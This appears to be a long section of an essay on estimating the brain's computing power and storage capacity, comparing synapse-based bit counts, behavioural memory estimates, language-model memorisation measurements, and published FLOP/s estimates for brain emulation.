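The precision above which digital computation needs fewer resources than analogue depends on the materials and the task. Sarpeshkar (2014), in *Analog synthetic biology*, calculated this threshold for addition in yeast cells. A cell can add two quantities by letting two genes make the same protein, whereas a 10-bit digital version would need 163 logic gates made of genes. Analogue addition used less energy up to nearly 10 bits and fewer molecules up to nearly 8. At 10 bits, either method would take almost the cell's entire energy supply. If the digital gates could work with a tenth as many molecules, the energy threshold would fall to about 7 bits.

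These figures don't carry over to neurons, but the general argument should, since noise increases the resources needed for precision in any material. Sarpeshkar concludes that the brain probably computes in a hybrid way and that this is an important reason why it can run on about 12 watts. Neurons mix graded voltages and spikes, which fits his account. But his argument is about what would be efficient, and the brain may have evolved this mixture partly for other reasons.

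### How this changes estimates

Because a brain corrects errors, it performs fewer reliable operations than there are physical events in it. If 100 neurons carry noisy copies of one quantity, a program can store the quantity once and use only about 3.3 extra bits to match the precision of their average. A simulation of all 100 neurons does nearly a hundred times as much computation as necessary.

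Grid cells show how large the difference could be. With 12 spacings and 1,000 to 10,000 neurons per spacing, between 12,000 and 120,000 neurons keep track of an animal's position. The simple neuron model in the previous section needed 4,000 FLOP/s per neuron with a time step of 1 millisecond, so simulating these neurons would take about 5 × 10^7 to 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s, even without their synapses. An ordinary program could store the position as two 12-bit numbers, which would be enough to locate the animal to within 10 cm over 300 metres. Updating both numbers five times a second, with a multiplication and an addition for each, takes 20 FLOP/s, millions of times less than simulating the neurons.

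No one can apply the same reduction to the whole brain, because it requires knowing what quantity the neurons represent, and researchers do not know this for most neurons. The calculation also assumes that grid cells do nothing except track position, but neurons that seem to be copies of one another may differ in ways that matter to some other task.

Using physics to compute pushes estimates in the opposite direction, because one physical event may replace many digital operations. But the difference is smaller in FLOP than in transistors. Adding two currents may replace 224 transistors, but a program can do the same with one addition.

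The gap is wider for processes that take many steps to simulate, such as the spread of voltage through a branching dendrite. Suppose a neuron has 7,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second. If only the total input matters, one addition per spike is enough, or 7,000 FLOP/s. If the timing and place of each input matter, a program might divide the dendrites into 100 sections and update each one 10,000 times a second, using 10 FLOP per update. That takes 10^7 FLOP/s, about 1,400 times as much. The amount of detail needed depends on the brain's tasks, and a simpler formula might do the same job with far fewer FLOP.

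An estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain will be higher than necessary if it ignores redundancy, but it may be too low if it leaves out physical processes that do useful work. A safe estimate therefore allows generously for what dendrites and synapses might compute, and deducts nothing for redundancy unless we know what the redundant neurons represent.

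## Can what a brain stores be counted in bits?

The objection's third premise is that a brain has no fixed memory locations whose contents anyone could count. Slate's *How Much Can Your Brain Actually Process?* gives a popular version. It reports estimates of human long-term memory from 100 megabytes to 10 exabytes, a range of 11 orders of magnitude. It argues that asking how much a brain stores is like asking how much information is in a car engine, where the only answer is "exactly one car engine", because analogue information is inseparable from the material that holds it.

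Factories make interchangeable engines from drawings that give each dimension to within a tolerance. Differences within the tolerance don't affect how the engine runs, so a finite number of bits is enough to specify one. Counting what a brain stores likewise requires knowing which physical differences affect its later behaviour despite noise. If part of a brain has n states that differ in this way, it can hold log2 n bits when they are all equally likely, and less when some are more common than others.

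People who call the brain's storage too flexible to count may mean any of five things:

- synaptic strengths are graded;
- many memories share the same synapses;
- the brain may also store information outside its synapses;
- the neurons that represent a memory change over time;
- recall rebuilds a memory instead of reading out a copy.

None of these rules out a count, but most of them change what researchers have to count.

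### How many strengths can a synapse have?

Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps on the receiving neuron's dendrites. A synapse on a larger spine is usually stronger, so researchers can estimate its strength from the spine's size. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) used spine size to measure how precisely experience sets a synapse's strength. An axon sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes and belong to the same neuron, so they should end up equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

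The researchers used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. They found 10 suitable pairs and added 7 from two other rats. The two spine heads in a typical pair differed in volume by about 12 per cent, or a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. Spines that shared an axon but not a dendrite were no more alike than random pairs, so the similarity within the pairs probably came from their shared history.

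The largest spine head was about 60 times the size of the smallest. To count the sizes that noise leaves distinguishable, Bartol and colleagues divided this range into steps, using the formula

N = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × z)

Here z depends on how often an observer must assign a spine to the correct step. They required 69 per cent, a common threshold in studies of perception, which makes z about 1.015 and N about 26. Each synapse could therefore store log2 26, or 4.7, bits. The threshold is lenient, but raising it to 95 per cent lowers the result only slightly, to 3.9 bits, with N between 14 and 15.

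This precision is surprising, because synapses often fail to release any transmitter when a spike arrives. A synapse that releases transmitter for half of all spikes would have to average over 145 spikes to reach a coefficient of variation of 0.083, which takes about two and a half minutes at one spike a second. A synapse that responds to only one spike in ten would need 1,306 spikes, or 22 minutes. Bartol and colleagues suggest that chemical reactions in the spine do this averaging. A single spike can't convey the stored strength this precisely, so the 4.7 bits describe how much a synapse can store, not how much it transmits with each spike.

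Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the block of tissue with a different method. They took the coefficient of variation, 0.12, from its 10 pairs alone and sorted all 288 spine heads into bins of that width. The spines filled 24 bins. A synapse could store 4.59 bits if every bin were equally common, but it stores 4.1 with the actual frequencies. The new method is less sensitive to unusual spines. Adding one very large spine from an earlier study raises the number of sizes from 24 to 25, whereas the older method gives 39. With so few pairs, the count of 24 still has a standard error of 5.4.

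Synapses in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, seem to store less. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2022), in *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus*, found only 5 distinguishable sizes there, or about 2 bits. The number of sizes rose to 10, or about 3 bits, after the researchers stimulated the synapses to produce long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in their strength. A synapse's capacity can therefore change with its history.

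Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected measurements from several mammals, including humans. They calculated 2 to 3 bits for a spine's volume or surface area and 4 to 5 bits for its length. These figures measure how much spines vary at an assumed resolution, but not all of that variation necessarily stores memories. In Bartol and colleagues' pairs, for example, the lengths of the spines' necks did not match well, so much of the variation in length may be unrelated to what the synapses have learned.

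A study of the mouse visual cortex raises the possibility that synapses store even less. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 neurons of one type. They could describe each synapse's size as either "small" or "large", plus a graded variation. In the 160 cases where one neuron had exactly two synapses on another, the two were both small or both large about 82 per cent of the time, but their graded variations were unrelated.

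If shared activity determines only whether a synapse is small or large, it stores at most 1 bit per synapse. The remaining, graded variation in size could be random fluctuation, though Dorkenwald and colleagues allow that it might also reflect activity in one neighbourhood of a dendrite. Their paired synapses were typically 46 micrometres apart and could be on different branches, whereas Bartol and colleagues' pairs were within a few micrometres of each other. The two-size pattern also disappeared when Dorkenwald and colleagues included synapses from axons whose cell bodies lay outside the sample. One bit is therefore a reasonable low estimate for some cortical synapses, but not for all.

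### From one synapse to a brain

Multiplying these measurements by the usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gives totals in terabytes (TB). One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits.

| Measurement | Bits per synapse | 10^14 synapses | 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues, rat hippocampus | 4.7 | 59 TB | 590 TB |
| Samavat and colleagues, same tissue | 4.1–4.6 | 51–57 TB | 510–570 TB |
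| Karbowski and Urban, volume or area | 2–3 | 25–38 TB | 250–380 TB |
| Samavat and colleagues, dentate gyrus | 2 | 25 TB | 250 TB |
| Dorkenwald and colleagues, shared part | at most 1 | 13 TB | 130 TB |

Uncertainty about the number of synapses affects the total more than disagreement about bits per synapse does. Most measurements come from small samples of rodent tissue, so applying them to every synapse in a human brain is a large extrapolation.

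Some later papers misquote the best-known result, Bartol and colleagues' finding that a synapse has 26 distinguishable states and can therefore store 4.7 bits. Sharma, for instance, cites them for "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse". A synapse with 4.7 states could store 2.2 bits, which would reduce the total by more than half. The error matters little in Sharma's paper, which adopts a rounded total of 1,000 terabytes.

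### Many memories in the same synapses

A computer file usually has its own storage locations, while one synapse may contribute to thousands of memories. The Hopfield network from the previous section shows how this works. Each stored pattern specifies which neurons are active. The weight between two neurons is the number of patterns in which they match minus the number in which they differ. If they match in two patterns and differ in a third, the weight is 1. All three patterns contribute to that weight, and changing it would affect the recall of each.

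Memories overlap in the same synapses, so they can't be counted one synapse at a time, but the network as a whole has a definite capacity. In 1985 the physicists Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that a large Hopfield network with N neurons can recall up to about 0.138N random patterns, with 1 or 2 per cent of the neurons wrong in each. If the network stores more patterns than that, they interfere with one another and recall fails.

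A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore recall about 138 patterns. Each weight then has 139 possible values, and because middle values are the most common, it holds about 4.6 bits on its own, close to Bartol and colleagues' figure for a synapse. Multiplying 4.6 bits by the network's 499,500 weights gives 2.3 million bits. But the weights were all calculated from 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each, so together they can't contain more than 138,000 bits about those patterns, or 0.28 bits per weight. The multiplied total is about 17 times too high because the weights are not independent.

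The totals in the table also treat every synapse as independent, so they may be too high as well. Theorists are still working out how to measure what synapses store jointly. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) derives approximate formulas for how much information single connections, pairs and larger groups carry about the stored patterns in similar networks.

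Capacity also depends on the learning rule. In a Hopfield network, weights can keep growing as the network learns, but the strength of real synapses is limited, so new memories gradually overwrite old ones. If each new memory resets a random fraction q of N synapses, an old memory lasts for about 1/q new ones. A smaller q makes memories last longer but also weaker, and a memory stands out from the others only if q is at least about 1/√N. The network can therefore keep only about √N recent memories, or about 1,000 for a million synapses.

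Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Complex synapses as efficient memory systems*, avoid this limit by modeling each synapse with several internal processes that operate at different speeds, so that it can learn quickly and forget slowly. The number of memories grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses. Going from a million synapses to a trillion would multiply the capacity by nearly a million, compared with a thousand under the square-root rule. *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* describes a model with only one timescale, whose capacity grows more slowly than the network, and suggests that adding more timescales could make the growth almost proportional.

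Graded strengths may add less storage capacity than one might expect. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated how much synapses with a limited number of strengths can store. Below a critical number of synapses per neuron, which they say is comparable to the numbers in biology, such synapses stored about as much as synapses with continuous, unlimited strengths. The learning rule can therefore affect capacity more than the number of strengths does, and nobody knows exactly which rules the brain uses.

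### What people can remember

In *How Much do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used people's performance on memory tests, rather than synapse counts, to estimate how much information they must have stored. He arrived at about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. Spread over 70 years of 16-hour days, that is about 0.7 bits per waking second.

One of his methods treated each remembered picture as a random code. Suppose somebody has seen 1,000 pictures and mistakes a new picture for an old one 10 per cent of the time. If each code has b bits, a new picture matches one of the 1,000 stored codes by chance with a probability of about 1,000/2^b. Setting this equal to 0.1 gives about 13 bits per picture. Recognising a picture requires only enough information to tell it apart from others, which is far less than the millions of bits a computer uses to store a photograph.

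The synaptic total based on 4.7 bits is between 470,000 and 4.7 million times Landauer's figure. Part of the gap is because he measured what people had learned, not how much they could have learned, just as files may fill only a small part of a disk. He made this distinction in the title of a follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). His tests were also limited to memories such as words and pictures, but a brain must store much more than that to see, walk and speak.

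Redundancy may explain some of the rest. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* favors Landauer's approach because having so many synapses doesn't prove that they all add to memory capacity. If thousands of synapses hold copies of the same information, a count of synapses greatly overstates how much distinct information the brain stores. No one has measured how much each explanation contributes.

The two figures are useful for different purposes. A model that copies the brain's synapses must store all their strengths, whatever they represent. A program that only has to do the brain's tasks might need much less storage, but 125 megabytes is not enough, because that figure leaves out most skills.

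### Storage outside synaptic strengths

Synapses in sea slugs change after learning, and signals in the amygdala get stronger when mice learn to fear something. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* describes this as support for the theory that the brain stores information mainly in synapses. But these findings don't show that synaptic strength is the only form of storage.

The pattern of connections can also store information. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives an upper bound of log2 n bits for the location of a new synapse that can form on any of n targets. With 10,000 nearby targets, that is 13.3 bits, nearly three times as much as the synapse's strength can store. Specifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits. Doing so for every synapse in the brain would take between 460 and 4,600 terabytes. According to the paper, however,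 a network may be unable to retrieve everything that an observer with a complete map could read.

A full anatomical record would be larger still. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, estimates the storage needed to record the identity, position and size of the terminals on both sides of each synapse. Much of that detail comes from how the brain grows, so a complete description would include it, but it is not necessarily part of memory.

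Properties of whole neurons would add much less than synapses, because a brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron. The lowest total at 4.7 bits per synapse is about 5,500 bits per neuron. Storing 5 bits for how easily each neuron fires would add less than 0.1 per cent to that. Storing 5 bits for the adjustable strength of each of 100 dendritic branches per neuron would add about 9 per cent.

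*Multi-State Neurons* (Worden, 2025) proposes that chemical messengers inside a neuron switch different groups of synapses on and off. With N kinds of messenger, each present or absent, a neuron could have 2^N states, which is only N bits. Worden suggests that astrocytes, a type of glial cell, may have similar states. Some human astrocytes touch a million synapses, so they could add substantially to the total if they stored something separate about each one. Worden says that no new experimental evidence supports the proposal.

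Long molecules could hold far more. A strand of RNA with 1,000 bases could encode 2,000 bits, so three independent strands per neuron would hold more than the lowest total calculated at 4.7 bits per synapse. Researchers have not found a mechanism that neurons could use to write experiences into such strands and read them back. If they did, the estimate would rise sharply, but bits would be easier to count from distinct bases than from the size of a synapse.

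Slate quotes the neurobiologist Paul Roossin on a roundworm that learns with only 302 neurons, although an artificial network of 302 units "can hardly do anything". This is a good reason to think that it takes more than one simple unit to represent a neuron, but it doesn't show that no finite number would be enough.

### When the neurons change

Even if researchers knew everywhere the brain stores information, the meaning of each neuron's activity might change over time. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes experiments in which animals repeatedly navigated the same virtual environment. The relationship between the activity of individual neurons in the parietal cortex and behaviour kept changing over many days, long after the animals had learned the task. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

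The brain can keep a memory stable while neurons' firing rates change, if the changes cancel out. Suppose a downstream cell responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If one falls from 8 to 5 spikes a second and the other rises from 2 to 5, the sum remains 10 and the downstream cell responds as before.

Recordings suggest that something similar happens in the hippocampus. In *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022) followed large groups of neurons for more than a month as mice explored enclosures of different shapes. Most of the drift did not affect the combination of activity that identified the enclosure, so weeks later the researchers could still tell from the recordings which enclosure a mouse was in.

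Drift isn't necessarily random decay. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) found that suppressing one group of cells in the dentate gyrus greatly reduced drift in the part of the hippocampus that receives their signals. The drift also occurred mostly around transitions between episodes instead of building up steadily. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* reviews several explanations, including that drift is a fault the brain must compensate for, that it helps continual learning, and that it marks when experiences happened.

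Some of the measured drift may not involve memory. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* points out that changes in an animal's arousal or running can alter activity throughout the brain. Other studies have found stable responses, and *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* describes drifting and fixed codes as competing accounts, each with experimental support.

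Drift makes it harder to find out what a neuron represents, because that may have changed since last month, but it doesn't prevent us from measuring the brain's capacity. A solid-state drive also moves data between physical cells to even out wear, without changing how much it can hold. But if some of the changes in a brain erase information, an estimate has to specify how long a memory must last, since a synapse might store 4 bits for an hour but only 1 bit for a year.

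### Recall that rebuilds

People often recall an event by combining a few stored details with general knowledge, which is one reason they sometimes remember things that never happened. A count of stored bits can allow for this by including only what the person could not have worked out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that is asked for 2^100 and gives all 31 digits. Storing 31 random digits would take about 103 bits, but a model that can do arithmetic doesn't need to have memorised these ones.

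Language models resemble brains in that most of the facts they store have no fixed address. Their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, do have fixed addresses on a chip, but each fact depends on many parameters, each of which contributes to many facts. Researchers can still sometimes find and edit a particular fact.

Morris and colleagues measured how much such models can memorise by training them on random sequences, because general knowledge doesn't help to predict these and the number of bits they contain is known exactly. They then calculated how many fewer bits they needed to describe the sequences when they used the trained model. With more training data, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average stored in each from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, an increase of only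 9 per cent.

Other experiments give different figures:

- *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter for models that learned invented biographies.
- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines earlier results into a range of 2 to 4 bits, as a basis for estimating the size of models from the facts they know.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits for models that learned random labels, and notes that its measurements show what the models achieved and not the most they could store.

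A bit count for a trained network therefore depends on the task and the training, as it does for a Hopfield network, but it is still precise enough to be useful. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise only 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of that text, so it can't have kept copies of most of it. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to rely more on general patterns.

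Language models also have overlapping memories and reconstructive recall, and researchers have measured their capacity. This is strong evidence against the claim that these features make storage uncountable, but it is not evidence that a synapse stores 3.6 bits. Engineers can list all of a model's parameters and train it on random data until it can hold no more, whereas neuroscientists have no complete list of the states that store information in a brain, and nobody has filled a person's memory to its limit. The third premise is correct that brains lack numbered locations, but this makes their storage hard to measure rather than uncountable.

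### What storage adds to the computation

A storage total in terabytes doesn't translate directly into FLOP/s, since a machine may read some of its memory constantly and the rest hardly ever. But it affects how large the machine must be. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing 59 to 590 terabytes of synaptic strengths would take about 200 to 2,000 chips. The arithmetic could require far fewer chips. If each synapse receives one spike a second and each spike requires one addition, the total is 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, at most 2 per cent of a single chip's peak speed in four-bit arithmetic.

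The program also has to read the strengths from memory. Sharma gives the chip's bandwidth as about 22 terabytes a second, enough to read its entire memory 76 times a second. That is ample if the program reads a strength only when a spike arrives, although scattered reads are slower than reading long blocks in order. If the program reads every strength once a millisecond, it needs about 13 times as many chips, or 2,700 to 27,000.

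Learning adds work because the program must update the synapse strengths and write them back. If each spike requires 10 FLOP to adjust a synapse based on recent activity on both sides, the total rises to between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s. Doing the same update every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, would take a thousand times as much computation.

Slow changes take less computation to simulate than fast ones. If a synapse's size depends on activity averaged over several minutes, the program can keep a running total and adjust the size only occasionally. Even a synapse with many internal processes, like those in Benna and Fusi's model, need not require much more arithmetic. If each process needs updating half as often as the next fastest, updating all of them takes less than twice as much work as updating the fastest alone. But storing ten values per synapse would still take ten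 times as much memory as storing one.

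## Why do counts of the brain's parts give such different answers?

To make a mechanistic estimate, a researcher counts the brain's parts, works out how much arithmetic it takes to model each one, and multiplies. Researchers roughly agree on the counts but disagree about the models, which differ by factors of thousands or millions in how much arithmetic they require.

### Building an estimate

Carlsmith includes a process only if it changes the signals that cells send to one another, since a process whose effects stay inside a cell can't affect what the brain does. He divides the processes he includes into carrying spikes across synapses, determining when each neuron fires, and learning.

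The first part is a simple product:

synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per spike at a synapse

He uses the usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike a second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average, but the brain could not supply enough energy for that. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings also tend to overstate the average because electrodes pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are almost silent.

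One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike only adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 leaves room for details such as how the current through a synapse rises and fades, for which Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP in 2010. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17.

Firing decisions might seem to add little, since a brain has thousands of times as many synapses as neurons. But a program can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, whereas it may have to update each neuron's voltage a thousand times a second. That roughly cancels the difference in numbers. Carlsmith considers three fairly simple models:

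- A unit like those in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes about 100 FLOP/s.
- Izhikevich's model takes 13,000 FLOP/s. It reproduces firing patterns that the simplest spiking models can't, such as a neuron that slows down as a stimulus continues.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which follow the flow of ions through the membrane, take about 1.2 million FLOP/s.

For 10^11 neurons, these come to roughly 10^13, 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

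Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP for learning per spike at a synapse, though it may take less than 1. If a synapse strengthens or weakens according to recent activity on both sides, each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the method that trains most AI systems, roughly doubles the arithmetic needed to run a network. New connections grow too slowly to add much computation. In adult mice, 3 to 5 per cent of the spines that carry synapses appear or disappear over two weeks. If 5 per cent of 10^15 synapses did so, there would be about 40 million changes a second. Even if each change took a million FLOP, the total would be only 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

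Carlsmith adds nothing for other kinds of signal, mostly because they are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. For example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of a neuropeptide. Electrical synapses are harder to leave out because current passes through them continuously, so a program might have to update them every millisecond. If so, they would make up most of the synaptic total unless they were at least a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses.

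His overall range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he describes its ends as "neither principled nor fully independent". He started with one FLOP per spike and then checked how many complications a further factor of 100 would cover.

### Changing one factor at a time

The table starts from a brain with 10^15 synapses and 10^11 Izhikevich neurons that each spike once a second on average. Each spike at a synapse takes one FLOP for the signal and one for learning. Each later row changes only one of these assumptions.

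| Change | Total FLOP/s | Compared with the starting total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 × 10^15 | 1 |
| 10^14 synapses | 1.5 × 10^15 | 0.45 times |
| 0.1 spikes a second | 1.5 × 10^15 | 0.45 times |
| 10 spikes a second | 2.1 × 10^16 | 6.5 times |
| 100 FLOP per spike for the signal | 1.0 × 10^17 | 31 times |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 1.2 × 10^17 | 37 times |
| One FLOP per synapse every millisecond for the signal | 1.0 × 10^18 | 300 times |
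| A deep artificial network for each neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 600,000 times |

The quantities that biologists could determine by counting affect the total least. Assuming a tenth as many synapses only about halves it, because calculating whether each neuron fires takes the same amount of computation as before. The largest increases come from choices about the program, such as whether it updates a synapse that has received no spike, and above all from the choice of neuron model.

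### What the published figures assume

Most older estimates multiply synapses by spikes, but they differ in what they count as an operation. In 1989 Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 spikes a second to get 10^16 operations a second. In 1996 Robert Freitas also assumed 10 spikes a second, but with only 10^13 synapses, and treated each spike as one bit. He then divided by 64, because a large computer handles numbers 64 bits at a time, and got about 10^12. That division accounts for nearly two of the four orders of magnitude between the estimates, though it is based on computer design rather than anything about brains. A 64-bit multiplication combines two numbers, while 64 spikes at different synapses may each require a separate addition.

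Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate started with 2.4 × 10^14 synapses and 5 spikes a second, or 1.2 × 10^15 events a second. He allowed at least 50 FLOP for each event, 40 for the shape of the current and 10 for learning, which gave 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, meant as a lower bound. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations for each of 10^16 events, to cover interactions within dendrites, and reached 10^19. In 2015 Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, included possible computation in dendrites and other parts of the neuron and reached 10^21.

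Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, start from groups of neurons instead of single synapses. They calculate that a group uses the least energy when its cell bodies lie on the surface of a sphere, and they simulate small groups of this kind. For one way of connecting ten neurons, the spike pattern took 288 milliseconds to repeat. They propose that the brain stores information in such repeating patterns and processes it in groups whose activity doesn't repeat.

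Ma and Guo then convert this design into floating-point operations in two ways. One treats the output of a single spike as equivalent to several operations, and the other uses the amount of memory the design can work on each second. The results are 1.72 × 10^18 and 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. These are maximum figures for a hypothetical design, which they concede is not well suited to floating-point arithmetic. Simulations of a few neurons can't establish that a whole brain works this way, so the close agreement between the two figures is weak evidence for either.

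In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom made the widest set of estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. AI Impacts lists the three levels that participants in their workshop found most plausible: a network of spiking neurons, the electrical behaviour of each part of a cell, and the metabolome (the chemicals in the cell's metabolism). The estimates for these three levels alone span seven orders of magnitude. The neuroscientist Henry Markram gave a figure of about 4 × 10^29 in 2018 for emulating individual molecules, the level that needed the most computing power in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates.

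| Estimate | Operations per second | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 10^12 | One bit per spike, 64 bits per operation |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^15 | Populations of neurons are enough |
| Merkle | 10^16 | One operation per spike at a synapse |
| Sarpeshkar | 6 × 10^16 | At least 50 FLOP per spike at a synapse |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18 | Network of spiking neurons |
| Ma and Guo | 1.7–6.2 × 10^18 | Spherical groups with repeating activity |
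| Kurzweil | 10^19 | 1,000 calculations per spike at a synapse |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | Extra computation in dendrites and elsewhere |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^22 | Electrical behaviour of each part of a cell |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^25 | Metabolome |
| Markram | 4 × 10^29 | Real-time molecular simulation |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^43 | Random behaviour of single molecules |

The two molecular figures differ by more than 13 orders of magnitude, so the level of detail does not by itself determine how much computing power a simulation needs. The modeller also has to choose the time step and how much arithmetic to do for each item. Carlsmith notices a similar but smaller problem in Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking network. Their usual method would multiply 10^15 items by 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps a second, which gives 10^19 FLOP per second, but they report 10^18.

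### How complicated is one neuron?

Simple neuron models predict spikes fairly well. In a 2012 review by Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner, such models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. But the experimenters had injected current straight into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, so the test left out the part of the neuron most likely to need a complicated model.

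David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London took the dendrites into account in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They began with a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal neuron, fed it random spikes through 1,278 inputs, and trained an artificial network to predict the model's voltage and spikes to the millisecond. They needed a network with five to eight layers to match the model accurately.

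Carlsmith calculated how much computation a seven-layer version from an earlier draft would need. Each layer has 128 channels and takes input from the last 35 time steps. For every millisecond, the first layer needs 1,278 × 35 × 128 multiplications, or about 5.7 million, and the other six need about 3.4 million in total. Each multiplication comes with an addition. After rounding up, this gives 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron and 2 × 10^21 for 10^11 neurons. Most of the first layer's inputs are zero, since few synapses receive a spike in a given millisecond. A program that skipped the zeros would still need about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s to run the other six layers for all 10^11 neurons.

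Much of the difficulty in imitating the detailed model came from NMDA receptors, channels that open properly only when neurotransmitter is present and the local voltage is already raised. Inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite can therefore reinforce one another. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors' effects from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it.

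### A much smaller imitation

Beniaguev and colleagues thought somebody might find a smaller network, and released their data to help. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) used the data to find one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. They suspected that the original kind of network was badly suited to imitating a neuron. It has no memory, so it has to process a long stretch of past input at every step, whereas a neuron carries traces of its recent past in its voltage and chemistry.

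Their ELM neuron works as follows:

1. Each incoming spike leaves a trace that fades with time.
2. A small network with one hidden layer combines these traces with the neuron's current memory.
3. The result updates a set of memory units, each of which fades at its own rate.
4. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the probability of a spike.

This model needed about 53,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, compared with about 10 million for the earlier network. A second version, which first adds up neighbouring inputs as if they were on the same dendritic branch, needed only 8,104. Both passed the accuracy threshold that Beniaguev and colleagues had proposed. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, a model at that threshold rates the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.1 per cent of the time.

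Parameter counts can be converted to FLOP/s by assuming that each parameter, in both kinds of network, takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per millisecond. The smallest of the three models then needs about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a brain. The detailed model that all three imitate needs far more computation, and Carlsmith's very rough figure for a brain made of such models is 10^24 FLOP/s.

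The same modelled neuron gives whole-brain figures of about 10^24, 2 × 10^21 or 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, depending on the program. The largest is about 600,000 times the smallest. All three programs describe the same cell, so none of this gap reflects disagreement about biology. The 2021 result showed that one kind of network needed to be large, which does not establish 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s as a requirement.

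However, a score of 99.1 per cent may still leave differences that matter. If a neuron fires once a second, the other 999 milliseconds contain no spike, so a model that wrongly predicts a spike in 1 per cent of them adds about ten false spikes each second. Spieler and colleagues accept that the size of model required depends on what counts as a good fit. A still smaller version, with 5,329 parameters, also passed the threshold, but it takes about nine times as much arithmetic as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. A model may not need to predict every spike to the millisecond, though, to perform the brain's tasks.

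### What dendrites add

Spieler and colleagues also tested which features of their model mattered. It needed 10 to 20 memory units, many more than simple neuron models have, and performed much worse without the hidden layer. But summing the inputs within each branch before further processing hardly hurt its performance. At least in this neuron, most of the complicated interaction seems to happen between branches.

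That fits an argument Carlsmith heard from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Dendrites form a tree, so each input goes to one branch and the branches can't all exchange signals freely. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them takes 1,000 FLOP, and a non-linear function at the cell body might take 10 more, or 1,010 in total. If the inputs first go to ten branches, each with its own non-linear function, the total rises only to 1,120. Even a separate function for every input would multiply the original 1,010-FLOP total by no more than about 11.

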